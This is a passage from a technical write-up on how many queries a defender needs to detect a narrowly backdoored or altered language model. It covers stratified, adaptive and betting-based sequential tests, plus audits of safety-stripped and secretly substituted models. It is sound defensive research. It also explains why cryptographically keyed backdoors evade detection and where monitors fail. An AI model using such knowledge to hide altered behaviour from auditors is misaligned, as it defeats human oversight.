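- For a defender who can only send queries, the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. An attacker can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ.
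- For a defender who also has the weights and the training data, the results cover only certain simple training methods. They assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish a model with the backdoor from one trained honestly.

Srivastava proves a related result for tests that use only queries, assuming there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. The result also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function independently, because otherwise they could easily construct triggers.

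All these results assume that some cryptography is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. The theorem about queries needs only one secure signature scheme, so breaking some schemes doesn't refute it.

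The evidence on lattices is mixed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack is currently far from practical, and the group considers the findings evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, the kind the backdoor result relies on.

More important for the defender, these backdoors respond only to inputs prepared by someone with the secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* points out that such inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since random tests would otherwise find them. An alteration that affects everyone who asks about a certain politician needs no key, so cryptography can't hide it from ordinary users. If it affects one query in a thousand, a defender will trigger it about once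 in every thousand random queries.

### The minimum for a thousand named topics

For an alteration on an ordinary topic, the limits are therefore statistical. In the running example, suppose the defender has the right list of 1,000 topics, knows that the trusted model's rate is 5% on each, and divides the queries to the suspect model evenly among them. Even a defender who knew which topic had been altered would need 16 answers on it for the best test to have a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. A defender who doesn't know needs at least 16 queries on every topic, or 16,000 in all.

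Naming the altered topic takes more. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often a guess among M equally likely possibilities can be right:

probability of a correct guess ≤ ( information in the data + ln 2 ) / ln M

With M = 1,000 topics, ln M is about 6.9 nats. Each answer on the altered topic provides at most 0.225 nats of information, the KL divergence of the suspect model's judged answers from the trusted model's. To identify the altered topic 80% of the time, the defender therefore needs at least 22 queries per topic, or 22,000 in all.

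Both figures are several hundred times smaller than the 7 million queries the pooled test would need with the same knowledge of the trusted model, so a test that compares the models topic by topic could need far fewer queries. But neither figure guarantees that a test with so few queries exists.

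## Dividing the queries among topics

The pooled test needs about 15 million queries to each model because it adds up the flagged answers from all thousand topics before comparing the models. A defender who records each prompt's topic can use the same prompts to compare the models one topic at a time, so the 999 unaltered topics no longer obscure the difference on the altered one.

### One test per topic

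A stratified test compares the two models on each topic separately and raises an alarm if any topic shows a large enough difference. At the usual 5% level, a thousand comparisons would produce about 50 false alarms, so the defender has to make each comparison stricter. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall false alarm rate α equally among the K topics, giving each a rate of α/K. The probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the topics' individual rates, K × α/K = α, even if the results on different topics are correlated.

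The formula for a known topic then gives the number of queries per topic, with z_{α/K} in place of z_α. In the running example, α/K is 0.00005, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.891 standard errors. The number of queries per topic rises from 36 to 132, for a total of 132,000 per model, less than 1% of what the pooled test needs.

The square of z_{α/K} is roughly 2 ln(K/α), so the number of queries per topic grows only with the logarithm of K, and the total grows as K log K. The pooled test's total grows as K², because each topic makes up 1/K of the queries.

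| Topics | Stratified, per topic | Stratified, total | Pooled, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 690 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 132,000 | 15 million |
| 10,000 | 162 | 1.6 million | 1.5 billion |

These figures use the normal approximation, which can be badly wrong at such small false alarm rates. The error is largest when the defender knows that the trusted model's rate is 5% and queries only the suspect model. The approximation then gives 37 queries per topic, with an alarm at eight or more flagged answers. But the exact binomial probability of eight or more on an unaltered topic is about 0.0004, eight times the intended level. Over a thousand topics, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 58 queries per topic, with an alarm at 12 or more flagged answers.

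With two models, the defender can use Fisher's exact test, an exact version of the permutation test for counts of flagged answers. With 132 queries per topic, its power in the running example is about 76%, and reaching 80% takes about 140. The total is therefore about 140,000 queries per model, close to the approximation. Fisher's test keeps its guarantee on false alarms whatever the base rate is on each topic, which makes it conservative. Its overall false alarm rate in this example is only about 1%.

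If the defender runs the trusted model on their own hardware, they can query it as often as they like and measure its rate on every topic precisely. Only queries to the suspect model are then limited, and the relevant total is 58,000.

Stratifying also makes small judging errors less harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1.02% of one model's answers and 1.00% of the other's, that gap can distort the result of the pooled test, but it barely affects a comparison of 140 answers per topic.

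### When several topics differ slightly

With the Bonferroni correction, the test result depends only on the most extreme topic. But an alteration might shift many topics a little, for example by making a model slightly more favorable to one political party in answers about taxes, schools, policing and dozens of other subjects. Perhaps no single topic would then stand out, even though more of them lean the same way than chance would explain.

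Higher criticism is a test for this situation. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is excited that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels:

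1. Calculate a p-value for each topic, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍K₎.
3. For each rank i, compare the fraction of topics with p-values this small, i/K, with the fraction that chance would produce, p₍ᵢ₎.
4. Take the largest standardized excess, usually over the smaller half of the p-values:

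HC = max_i √K × ( i/K − p₍ᵢ₎ ) / √( p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) )

For 1,000 tests and a false alarm rate of 5%, Donoho and Jin's simulations give a critical value of 4.77 for the higher criticism statistic. Suppose 26 of 1,000 topics have p-values of 0.01 or less, when chance alone would produce 10 on average. The statistic is then at least 5.1, so the test raises an alarm even if no topic's p-value is close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005.

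With a single altered topic, higher criticism has no such advantage. If only the smallest p-value is unusual, it has to fall below about 0.00004 for the statistic to exceed 4.77, a slightly stricter threshold than Bonferroni's. Donoho and Jin often recommend a more stable version that skips all p-values below 1/K. That version would be a poor choice in the running example because it would practically exclude the one altered topic.

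Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapted the method to two tables of counts, which is the form the defender's data take. Each row is a topic, and each table holds one model's number of flagged answers per topic. If the models behave alike, each flagged answer on a topic is equally likely to have come from either of them, like a fair coin flip. With counts x and y, the p-value is

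p = Pr( | Bin(x + y, ½) − (x + y)/2 | ≥ | x − y |/2 )

For instance, if the trusted model gives 5 flagged answers on a topic and the suspect model gives 20, p is the probability that 25 coin flips split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5, which is about 0.004. We don't need to know the base rates to calculate this. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same approach for deciding who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, with words in place of topics, and the word "upon" distinguished the authors best.

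Donoho and Kipnis also worked out when the test succeeds. They assume that K^(1−β) of the K topics differ, so a larger β means fewer altered topics, and β = 1 means just one. If flagged answers are plentiful, their detection boundary translates into a number of queries per topic:

n per topic = ρ(β) × ln K / ( 2(√p1 − √p0)² )

ρ(β) = 2(β − ½) for β between ½ and ¾

ρ(β) = 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1

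Here p1 = p0 + δ is the suspect model's flagged rate on an altered topic. As K grows, the test becomes nearly perfect above this boundary and useless below it. For a Bonferroni test, the last line applies for all β from ½ to 1. Higher criticism and Bonferroni therefore have different boundaries only when β is below ¾, which means at least six altered topics out of a thousand. If the flagged rate rose from 5% to 8% on 16 of the thousand topics, the boundary would be about 195 queries per topic for higher criticism and about 265 for Bonferroni. In the running example, the boundary is about 90 queries per topic for both. With only a thousand topics, the change from useless to nearly perfect is gradual, and at 90 queries per topic the stratified test detects the alteration a little less than half the time.

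The critical value of 4.77 assumes continuous p-values, but the p-values are coarse when each topic has about seven flagged answers. The defender should therefore find the critical value by simulation. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023), which uses higher criticism to detect a few edited sentences in a machine-written document, also recommends simulating the critical value for the actual sample size.

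### Dropping topics that look normal

The stratified test uses 140 queries on every topic, although most topics appear to have no behavioral difference after a few dozen. A defender who can choose queries based on earlier answers can stop asking about those topics.

*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies a version of this problem with coins. A bag contains mostly light coins and a few heavy ones that land heads more often, and the player must find a heavy coin in as few flips as possible. If the player flips each coin only a few times, the total grows with the square of the heavy coins' rarity, as in the pooled test. Choosing the best fixed number of flips per coin reduces this to rarity times its logarithm, as in the stratified test. A player who decides after each flip whether to continue with the same coin can also avoid the logarithm. But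 the constants in such results can be large. Jamieson and colleagues quote an upper bound for an adaptive method that would come to about 400,000 flips in the running example, more than the stratified test needs, so the defender has to calculate the number of queries for a specific design.

A two-stage design is the simplest:

1. Ask both models 39 questions on each of the 1,000 topics. Keep the roughly 100 topics on which the suspect model looks worst compared with the trusted one.
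2. Ask both models 123 new questions on each remaining topic, and run a stratified test on the new answers alone, dividing α by the number of remaining topics.

Under the normal approximation, the altered topic has a 90% chance of passing each stage, or 81% overall. The total is 39,000 + 100 × 123, or about 51,000 queries per model.

An exact calculation gives a slightly better result. Suppose the defender keeps a topic if the suspect model gives at least three more flagged answers than the trusted model. About 9% of the unaltered topics then pass the first stage, and the altered one passes 96% of the time. The total drops to about 50,000 queries, and the overall power is roughly 85%.

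The first stage doesn't need a strict false alarm rate, because a topic that passes by chance only adds 123 queries. Geneticists use the same two-stage design to search for DNA variants linked to a disease. *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs* sets the first cut-off to save money rather than to control false alarms.

The defender can also reuse the first-stage answers in the final test. Topics reach that test partly because of those answers, so the correction has to count all the original topics. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* did this, keeping the correction for all 3,205 genes after most had dropped out. According to *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*, combining both stages gives more power than using the second alone. In the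 running example, a surviving topic would need about 140 answers per model in total, about 100 of them new. Reusing answers saves few queries overall, because most of the queries go to the first stage.

If the defender already knows the trusted model's rate, 20 queries per topic are enough for the first stage. The defender then keeps the roughly 76 topics with at least three flagged answers and sends 48 more queries on each. This layout uses about 24,000 queries in total and has 80% power. The following table compares the three layouts.

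| Layout | Queries to each model | Queries to the suspect model if the trusted rate is known |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 15 million | 7 million |
| Stratified | 140,000 | 58,000 |
| Two-stage | 50,000 | 24,000 |

Adding more stages saves more queries, but each added stage saves less than the last. By the normal approximation, a three-stage design needs about 40,000 queries per model. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyzes a procedure with many rounds. Each round measures the remaining items crudely and drops those whose result is below zero, which removes about half of the unaltered ones. The defender can therefore measure the remaining items more precisely each round without using many more queries overall. *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2012) describes a similar procedure in the search for extraterrestrial signals. Researchers measure a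 star at one frequency up to five times and move on as soon as one reading falls below a threshold.

### How much adaptive allocation can save

Castro (2014), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, proves a limit for every such strategy, however cleverly it chooses the next measurement. His theorem is about measurements with normally distributed noise, but the argument also works for judged answers:

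1. As before, the KL divergence between the transcripts from an unaltered model and an altered one is the expected number of queries on the altered topic, here counted for the unaltered model, times the KL divergence of one answer.
2. A test whose false alarm rate and miss probability add up to e needs a divergence of at least ln(1/(2e)) between the transcripts.
3. The expected numbers of queries on the K topics add up to at most the total, so at least one topic gets no more than a Kth of it. In the worst case, that is the altered topic.

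Together these give

total queries ≥ K × ln(1/(2e)) / KL

The bound contains K but not its logarithm. In the running example, with e = 0.25 and a KL divergence of 0.144 nats per answer, it comes to 4,800 queries. Using the two error rates separately in step 2, instead of their sum, raises this to about 9,300. Like the earlier lower bounds, this one assumes the defender knows the trusted model's behavior, so it should be compared with the design that needs 24,000 queries. No adaptive strategy can improve on that design by more than a factor of about 2.6.

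Castro also shows that a modified form of distilled sensing nearly reaches his bound, but only for normal noise and as the number of items grows without limit. Tánczos and Castro (2018) remark in *Adaptive Sensing for Estimation of Structured Sparse Signals* that adaptive and fixed layouts compare in essentially the same way under other kinds of noise.

If s topics are altered, the bound falls by a factor of s, because finding one is enough. The defender can get much of this reduction by testing a random subset of the topics. If ten of a thousand topics are altered, a random subset of 200 includes at least one of them about 90% of the time.

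Repeatedly halving the list would not do much better for the defender. Ten rounds would narrow a thousand topics down to one, but each round has to decide whether the altered topic is in a group, and the answers from the other topics in the group dilute the effect. The first round is a pooled test of 500 topics and needs about 3.7 million queries per model. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, prove a general result of this kind, that choosing measurements adaptively reduces the estimation error by little more than a logarithmic factor when each measurement may combine many items but has limited total strength.

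### Using prior knowledge

So far, every topic has had the same share of α and of the queries. Castro's argument shows that an even spread is best when the defender knows nothing in advance about which topic is altered. But a defender worried about political manipulation may think elections are a more likely target than gardening, and can use that belief without weakening the test's guarantee.

The Bonferroni argument requires only that the topics' false alarm rates add up to α, so they don't have to be equal. In a weighted test, topic i gets a weight w_i, and the test raises an alarm if

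p_i ≤ α × w_i / Σ_j w_j

*Frasian Inference* (2012) describes this as adding a little Bayesian reasoning to a method that keeps its ordinary guarantee. Poor weights reduce power but don't increase the false alarm rate.

Suppose the defender gives half of α to 20 likely topics and the other half to the remaining 980. With 132 queries on every topic, the approximate power rises from 80% to 96% on the likely topics and falls to 75% on the others. This split raises the overall chance of detection if the probability that the altered topic is among the 20 is higher than about one in four. More generally, *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) finds that if a few hypotheses get large weights and the rest stay close to the average, correct weights can increase power greatly, while wrong ones reduce it only slightly.

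Changing the order and number of queries can save far more. With their larger share of α, the 20 likely topics need only about 88 queries each, or 1,800 in all. The defender can test these first and continue only if they find nothing. If the altered topic has an even chance of being among the 20, the defender finds it within these 1,800 queries about 40% of the time. In the worst case, the defender must also test the other 980 topics, which need 141 queries each instead of 132, and the total is about 6% higher than with equal weights.

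Ranking a long list of topics is easier than choosing a weight for each. *Screening and Replication using the Same Data Set* ranks genetic markers by the power each test is likely to have, groups them into bins, gives each bin a share of α, and divides that share equally among the bin's markers. A defender could rank topics by how much harm an alteration would do or by how likely an attacker is to choose them.

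The strength of the expected effect matters too. For normally distributed data, *Frasian Inference* gives the best weights as

w_i = (K/α) × Φ̄( θ_i/2 + c/θ_i )

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, θ_i is the expected difference on topic i in standard errors, and c is a constant that makes the weights average one. The formula gives little weight to topics with a very large expected difference, since the test would detect it anyway, or with a very small one, since the test would probably miss it. Most of α goes to the topics in between.

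The defender has to choose the weights before seeing the answers. Giving a topic most of α after noticing its high flagged rate would raise false alarms far more often than planned. *Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies* distinguishes weights based on outside knowledge from weights estimated from the data, which need specially designed procedures. Keeping the weights secret also helps, because an attacker who knows them can choose a topic with a low weight.

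### Choosing the list of topics

These totals assume that one topic on the list matches the alteration exactly. A real list, which might come from a published taxonomy or from grouping users' prompts, will rarely include such a topic.

Topics that are too broad dilute the effect. If the defender merges the thousand topics into 100 groups of ten, the suspect model's flagged rate in the group with the altered topic is only 7%, compared with the usual 5%. Detecting that difference takes about 4,800 queries per group, so the total rises from 132,000 to about 480,000 per model, even though there are fewer comparisons to correct for.

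If the topics are too narrow, there are more comparisons and fewer answers for each. Suppose the defender splits each topic into ten, and the alteration affects all ten parts of one original topic. The test now has ten chances to detect it, so about 67 queries per part are enough, but with 10,000 parts the total is about 670,000. Higher criticism wouldn't reduce the total by much, because ten altered parts out of 10,000 corresponds to β = ¾, where its advantage over Bonferroni disappears.

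Errors in either direction thus require many more queries, but the defender can analyze the same answers at more than one level of detail. For instance, they could test the thousand topics with half of α and the 100 groups with the other half. The stricter threshold raises the number of queries per topic from 132 to 141, and the group tests need no extra queries. The group test may detect a change that slightly affects a whole group, even if the change is too weak to detect on any one topic.

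A topic can also have the right size but the wrong boundary. If the suspect model behaves differently on only half of a topic's prompts, such as those about one politician in a topic that covers two, the on-topic effect falls from 20 to 10 percentage points. The defender then needs about 390 queries per topic, three times as many as before. Varying the prompts within each topic reduces the risk of missing the altered half, but it doesn't raise the average effect across the topic.

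The most serious error is to leave the altered topic off the list. If the alteration doesn't leak into the listed topics, the test raises an alarm no more often than it would for an unaltered model, and more queries on those topics don't help. Suppose the test has 80% power for any listed topic and a false alarm rate of 5%. The overall chance of an alarm is about 76% if the list has a 95% chance of including the altered topic, and about 43% if it has a 50% chance. The defender can reserve some queries for random prompts outside the list, but without topic labels these have only the power of a pooled test.

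## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Most of the tests so far fix the number of queries in advance, although far fewer may sometimes be enough. If the judge flags three of the suspect model's first eight answers on a topic where it flags 5% of the trusted model's, the defender may already have enough evidence to raise an alarm. A sequential test lets the defender check the evidence after every answer and stop at any point without raising the false alarm rate.

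### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test doesn't allow a tester to stop as soon as the evidence seems sufficient. Suppose a tester flips a fair coin, tests for bias in either direction at the 5% level after every 100 flips, and stops at the first significant result. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and about 32% after 50. With no limit on the number of flips, the measured bias will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who continuously checks the p-value is therefore certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

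Dividing α among the checks would prevent this, but the defender would have to choose the number of checks in advance. The correction would also be stricter than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compared each of three real models with itself, running a standard two-sample test at the 5% level after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. Two of the models had false alarms in 2 of 24 runs each (8.3%), and the third had none. This is weak evidence that repeated checks raise the false alarm rate, since two false alarms in 24 runs would happen by chance fairly often at a true rate of 5%. The two sets of answers also came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the test assumes and so reduces false alarms.

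### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each answer, the defender calculates how much more likely the answers so far are under the altered model's distribution Q than under the trusted model's distribution P:

Λ = Π_i Q(y_i) / P(y_i)

The defender raises an alarm if Λ reaches an upper threshold, passes the model if Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise asks another question. Wald's approximate thresholds are

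upper threshold = power / α

lower threshold = (1 − power) / (1 − α)

For a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the stopping thresholds for Λ are 16 and 0.21. On the altered topic in the running example, a flagged answer multiplies Λ by 0.25/0.05 = 5, and an unflagged one multiplies it by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. An exact calculation shows that the test takes about 11 answers on average, whether or not somebody altered the model, compared with 16 for the fixed test with the same information.

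The expected number of answers depends on the KL divergence. If the answers come from the altered model, ln Λ grows on average by KL(Q‖P) per answer, which is 0.225 nats here. A defender who only wants to detect an alteration can drop the lower threshold and raise an alarm when Λ reaches 1/α. This takes roughly

n ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(Q‖P)

answers, or 3.0/0.225 ≈ 13 in the example. The exact average is about 16, because the last flagged answer usually carries Λ well past the threshold. That equals the size of the fixed test, but the fixed test misses one altered model in five, while this one always detects the alteration eventually. If the model is unaltered, ln Λ falls by 0.144 nats per answer on average and will probably never reach the threshold, so the defender also needs a budget or a rule for giving up.

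*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to calculate how many tokens it takes to declare one language model better than another. The evidence per token is the difference between the models' losses, where loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the losses differ by 0.01 nats per token, Λ reaches 20 after about 300 tokens. At first, the calculation treats tokens as independent, which they are not in real text.

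### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the defender to know exactly how the altered model behaves. Testing by betting removes this requirement. The defender starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. Every bet must be fair, meaning that it leaves the wealth unchanged on average if the null hypothesis is true. The defender rejects the null when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, this threshold is 20.

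In the running example, the defender can use Wald's ratios as bets. A flagged answer multiplies the wealth by 5 and an unflagged one by 0.79, and the average under the null is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.789 = 1. A short run might look like this:

| Answer | Flagged? | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.79 |
| 2 | No | 0.62 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.1 |
| 4 | No | 2.5 |
| 5 | No | 1.9 |
| 6 | Yes | 9.7 |
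| 7 | No | 7.7 |
| 8 | Yes | 38 |

The wealth passes 20 at the eighth answer, and the defender raises an alarm.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Nobody can make money on average from fair bets, even by choosing when to stop. Suppose a defender starts with a wealth of 1 and stops on reaching 20. If that happened in more than one run in 20, the average final wealth would exceed 1, which fair bets rule out. The defender can therefore check after every answer, and can add more queries if the first budget runs out, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. In this example, the actual rate is about 2.7%, because the wealth usually overshoots 20.

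The bet doesn't have to match the altered model. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, give a bet that works for any guess q at the suspect model's flagged rate. It multiplies the wealth by q/p0 after a flagged answer and by (1 − q)/(1 − p0) after an unflagged one. This is fair for every q, so a bad guess affects only the speed. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, shows that the average growth of the log wealth can never exceed KL(Q‖P), and that a wrong forecast reduces it by the KL divergence of the true distribution from the forecast. If the suspect model's true rate is 25%, the results are:

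| Rate the defender bets on | Average growth per answer | Approximate answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.133 nats | 23 |
| 25% | 0.225 nats | 13 |
| 50% | 0.094 nats | 32 |
| 70% | −0.205 nats | Wealth shrinks |

Guessing too low is thus safer than guessing far too high. The defender can also avoid guessing. Sandoval and colleagues describe a method from investment theory that spreads the wealth over all possible rates, so that most of it ends up on the rates that predict well. After n answers, the log wealth is at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 below that of the best single rate. In the example, the defender would need at most about 24 answers instead of about 13.

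If the base rate is unknown too, the defender can send each question to both models. The wealth grows by a factor of 1 + λ if the judge flags only the suspect model's answer, falls by a factor of 1 − λ if the judge flags only the trusted model's, and otherwise stays the same. When the rates are equal, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, so the bet is fair. The best λ in the example is 0.73, which gives 0.081 nats per pair and requires about 37 pairs, close to the 36 queries per model for the fixed test.

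Bortolato's own bet doesn't need a yes-or-no judgment. Applied to two language models, it would work as follows:

1. Draw one answer from the suspect model and M answers to the same prompt from the trusted model.
2. Give every answer a positive score that is higher the more the answer looks like the suspect model's.
3. Multiply the wealth by M + 1 times the suspect answer's share of the total score.

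If the models are identical, the suspect answer is just one more draw, as in the rank test, so its expected share is 1/(M + 1). For small differences, using M draws preserves a fraction M/(M + 1) of the wealth's growth, so with nine draws a tenth is lost. The trusted answers must come from the same prompt as the suspect answer. Bortolato proves that otherwise the wealth can grow exponentially even when the models are identical.

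### Splitting the stake over a thousand topics

A defender who does not know which topic differs can divide the initial wealth equally among the K topics and bet each share only on answers about its own topic. The total is still a fair game, so the alarm threshold remains 1/α. If only one topic differs, nearly all the winnings must come from its share, which starts at 1/K and therefore has to grow by a factor of about K/α.

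With a thousand topics, that factor is 20,000, and ln 20,000 is about 9.9. At 0.225 nats per answer, the defender needs about 44 answers on the altered topic, or 47 allowing for overshoot. Not knowing which topic is altered therefore only about triples the number of on-topic answers needed. If the base rate is unknown, the bet on pairs needs about 122 per topic.

The shares can also reflect prior beliefs. If half the stake is split evenly among 20 likely topics, each of their shares has to grow by a factor of only 800, which takes about 30 answers. The other 980 topics then need about 47 answers instead of 44.

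*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining such bets. Adding up the shares always raises an alarm at least as early as a Bonferroni correction, which waits for one topic alone to reach K/α. When one topic differs, both methods need on the order of ln(K/α)/Δ² answers per topic, where Δ is the size of the difference, ignoring a smaller logarithmic term. Multiplying the topics' wealths is much faster when most topics differ, because each differing topic adds evidence. In simulations with 250 data streams, the product typically reached its threshold within 50 steps when 75% of the streams were altered, but still hadn't reached it after 1,000 steps when only a few were.

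The product would also fail in the running example. With one question on each topic, the altered topic adds 0.225 nats on average, while the other 999 together lose about 144. Bharti and colleagues suggest putting half the stake on the sum and half on the product. This loses at most ln 2 nats, which about three more answers on the altered topic would recover, and it protects against the possibility that the change is broad.

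Collecting 44 to 47 answers on every topic takes about 45,000 queries. Most of these go to topics that look normal, and the defender can stop betting on them. Suppose the defender drops a topic once its share has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, which takes seven answers if none is flagged. About 70% of unaltered topics are dropped after exactly seven answers, and the average is about 11.6. The altered topic survives and raises the alarm about 81% of the time. The whole search takes about 12,000 queries to the suspect model, which is half as many as the two-stage design with a known base rate and close to the lower bound of about 9,300 for any adaptive strategy.

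Dropping a topic doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee, because the defender may decline any bet. If the defender works through the topics one at a time in random order and stops at the alarm, a successful search takes about 6,000 queries on average. Testing an unaltered model nearly always takes the full 12,000.

SPRUCE, a method from Sandoval and colleagues, chooses the next source of data by estimating how fast the wealth could grow on each one. They prove that as α approaches zero, its expected number of queries matches that of a tester who knew the best source from the start. In the running example, that tester needs about 13 answers. But the result holds only in the limit, where the search takes few queries compared with confirming the difference. At ordinary false alarm rates, most of the queries go into finding the topic. Confirming the difference would take 9,300 on-topic answers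 only if α were around 10^−900.

### An auditing test for language models

Richter and colleagues turned betting into a practical test for changes in a model's behavior. Each prompt goes to both models, and a scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If the trusted model's answer scores b and the suspect's scores b′, the test multiplies the wealth by the betting score

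( 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ) / e^τ

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to distinguish the two models by their scores. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot become negative. If both models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair when τ = 0.

The parameter τ (ε in the original) is a tolerance for harmless differences. The test measures the distance between two models as the largest average gap that any permitted network could produce between their scores. If that distance is at most τ, the numerator averages at most 1 + τ, which never exceeds e^τ, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The tolerance also slows the detection of real changes because it divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts when τ = 0.0038.

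In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and tested each for any change in toxicity, however small. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but didn't lower the eventual detection rate.

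In the second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic. One, whose tasks included detecting stereotypes, ended up more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, and the test still detected all five. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original.

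A third experiment, on translation, set the tolerance to the difference in Llama 3's translation scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, it found none in 600 prompts. Adding examples had improved the larger Llama's translations almost to the level of Aya's, so the tolerance was nearly as large as the difference between the two models.

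These changes were all broad. Removing a model's safety training affects its answers to many kinds of prompts, and replacing Llama with Aya affects every translation, so a large share of the queries provided evidence. The network φ receives only scores, not topics, so this is a pooled test. In the running example, the test would need about 14 million prompts to reach a wealth of 20, about as many as the pooled test with a fixed number of queries. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

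### Later sequential audits

Two later audits test whether a provider secretly sends some queries to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used prompts that ask for random output, and the substitute model answered 30% of them. A betting test detected more than 99% of substitutions within 200 queries. It needed an average of 28 queries to detect a model of a different size from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated model. It almost never detected a change in temperature. The false alarm rate was 0.45% for the betting test and 2.35% for Wald's test.

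*SLICE* (2026) adopts two of these prompts and explains why they work so well. Language models are poor random number generators, and each is biased differently, so the two models' replies barely overlap and a single reply is strong evidence of which model wrote it. For a narrow alteration, no prompt works this well unless the tester knows the topic.

Choosing prompts during the audit can reduce the number of queries, and did so by up to 61% in Bortolato's audit of a commercial-style language-model interface. Similarly, dropping topics in the running example reduces the number by about 75% because it moves queries to where the evidence is.

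Zhou and colleagues let the auditor learn which inputs to sample. Their audits test whether a system's accuracy falls below a set level on any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. An auditor who knew the failing subgroup needed as few as 15 to 25 observations. When the auditor didn't know it, a neural network predicted from each question's embedding where errors were likely, and the auditor sampled there. On clinical notes with 28 categories of information, the auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low accuracy. The auditor holds part of the stake in reserve for each possible starting time, to avoid losing all the wealth before the network has learned anything.

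This kind of learning works only if errors are common enough to find and also occur on similar questions. If an alteration affects one topic in a thousand and has a sharp boundary, answers on neighboring topics do not reveal it.

Zhou and colleagues run a second betting test, which can pass a system by rejecting the hypothesis that the auditor's search will find a failing subgroup. A pass is therefore only as convincing as the search. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) tests directly whether a difference is negligible, by running four one-sided tests at once. Labelling stops when the tests show that an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than a tolerance. A language model judges every prompt, and people label only a selection to correct its errors.

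When the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, choosing prompts to minimize the variance of the estimate required more human labels, because this rule rarely checked answers the judge was confident about. A single surprising label on one of those answers could have wiped out the test's wealth, so every bet had to stay small. The paper's own rule checks such answers more often and needed fewer labels than the alternatives. But it tests average accuracy over the whole pool of prompts, so a narrow alteration would usually count as negligible.

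## What searches of sampled text have found

The query counts so far assume a judge who knows which behavior to flag. A real defender may know neither the topic nor the behavior, and then has to search the answers for a difference nobody has described. Several groups have tried this on real models.

### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

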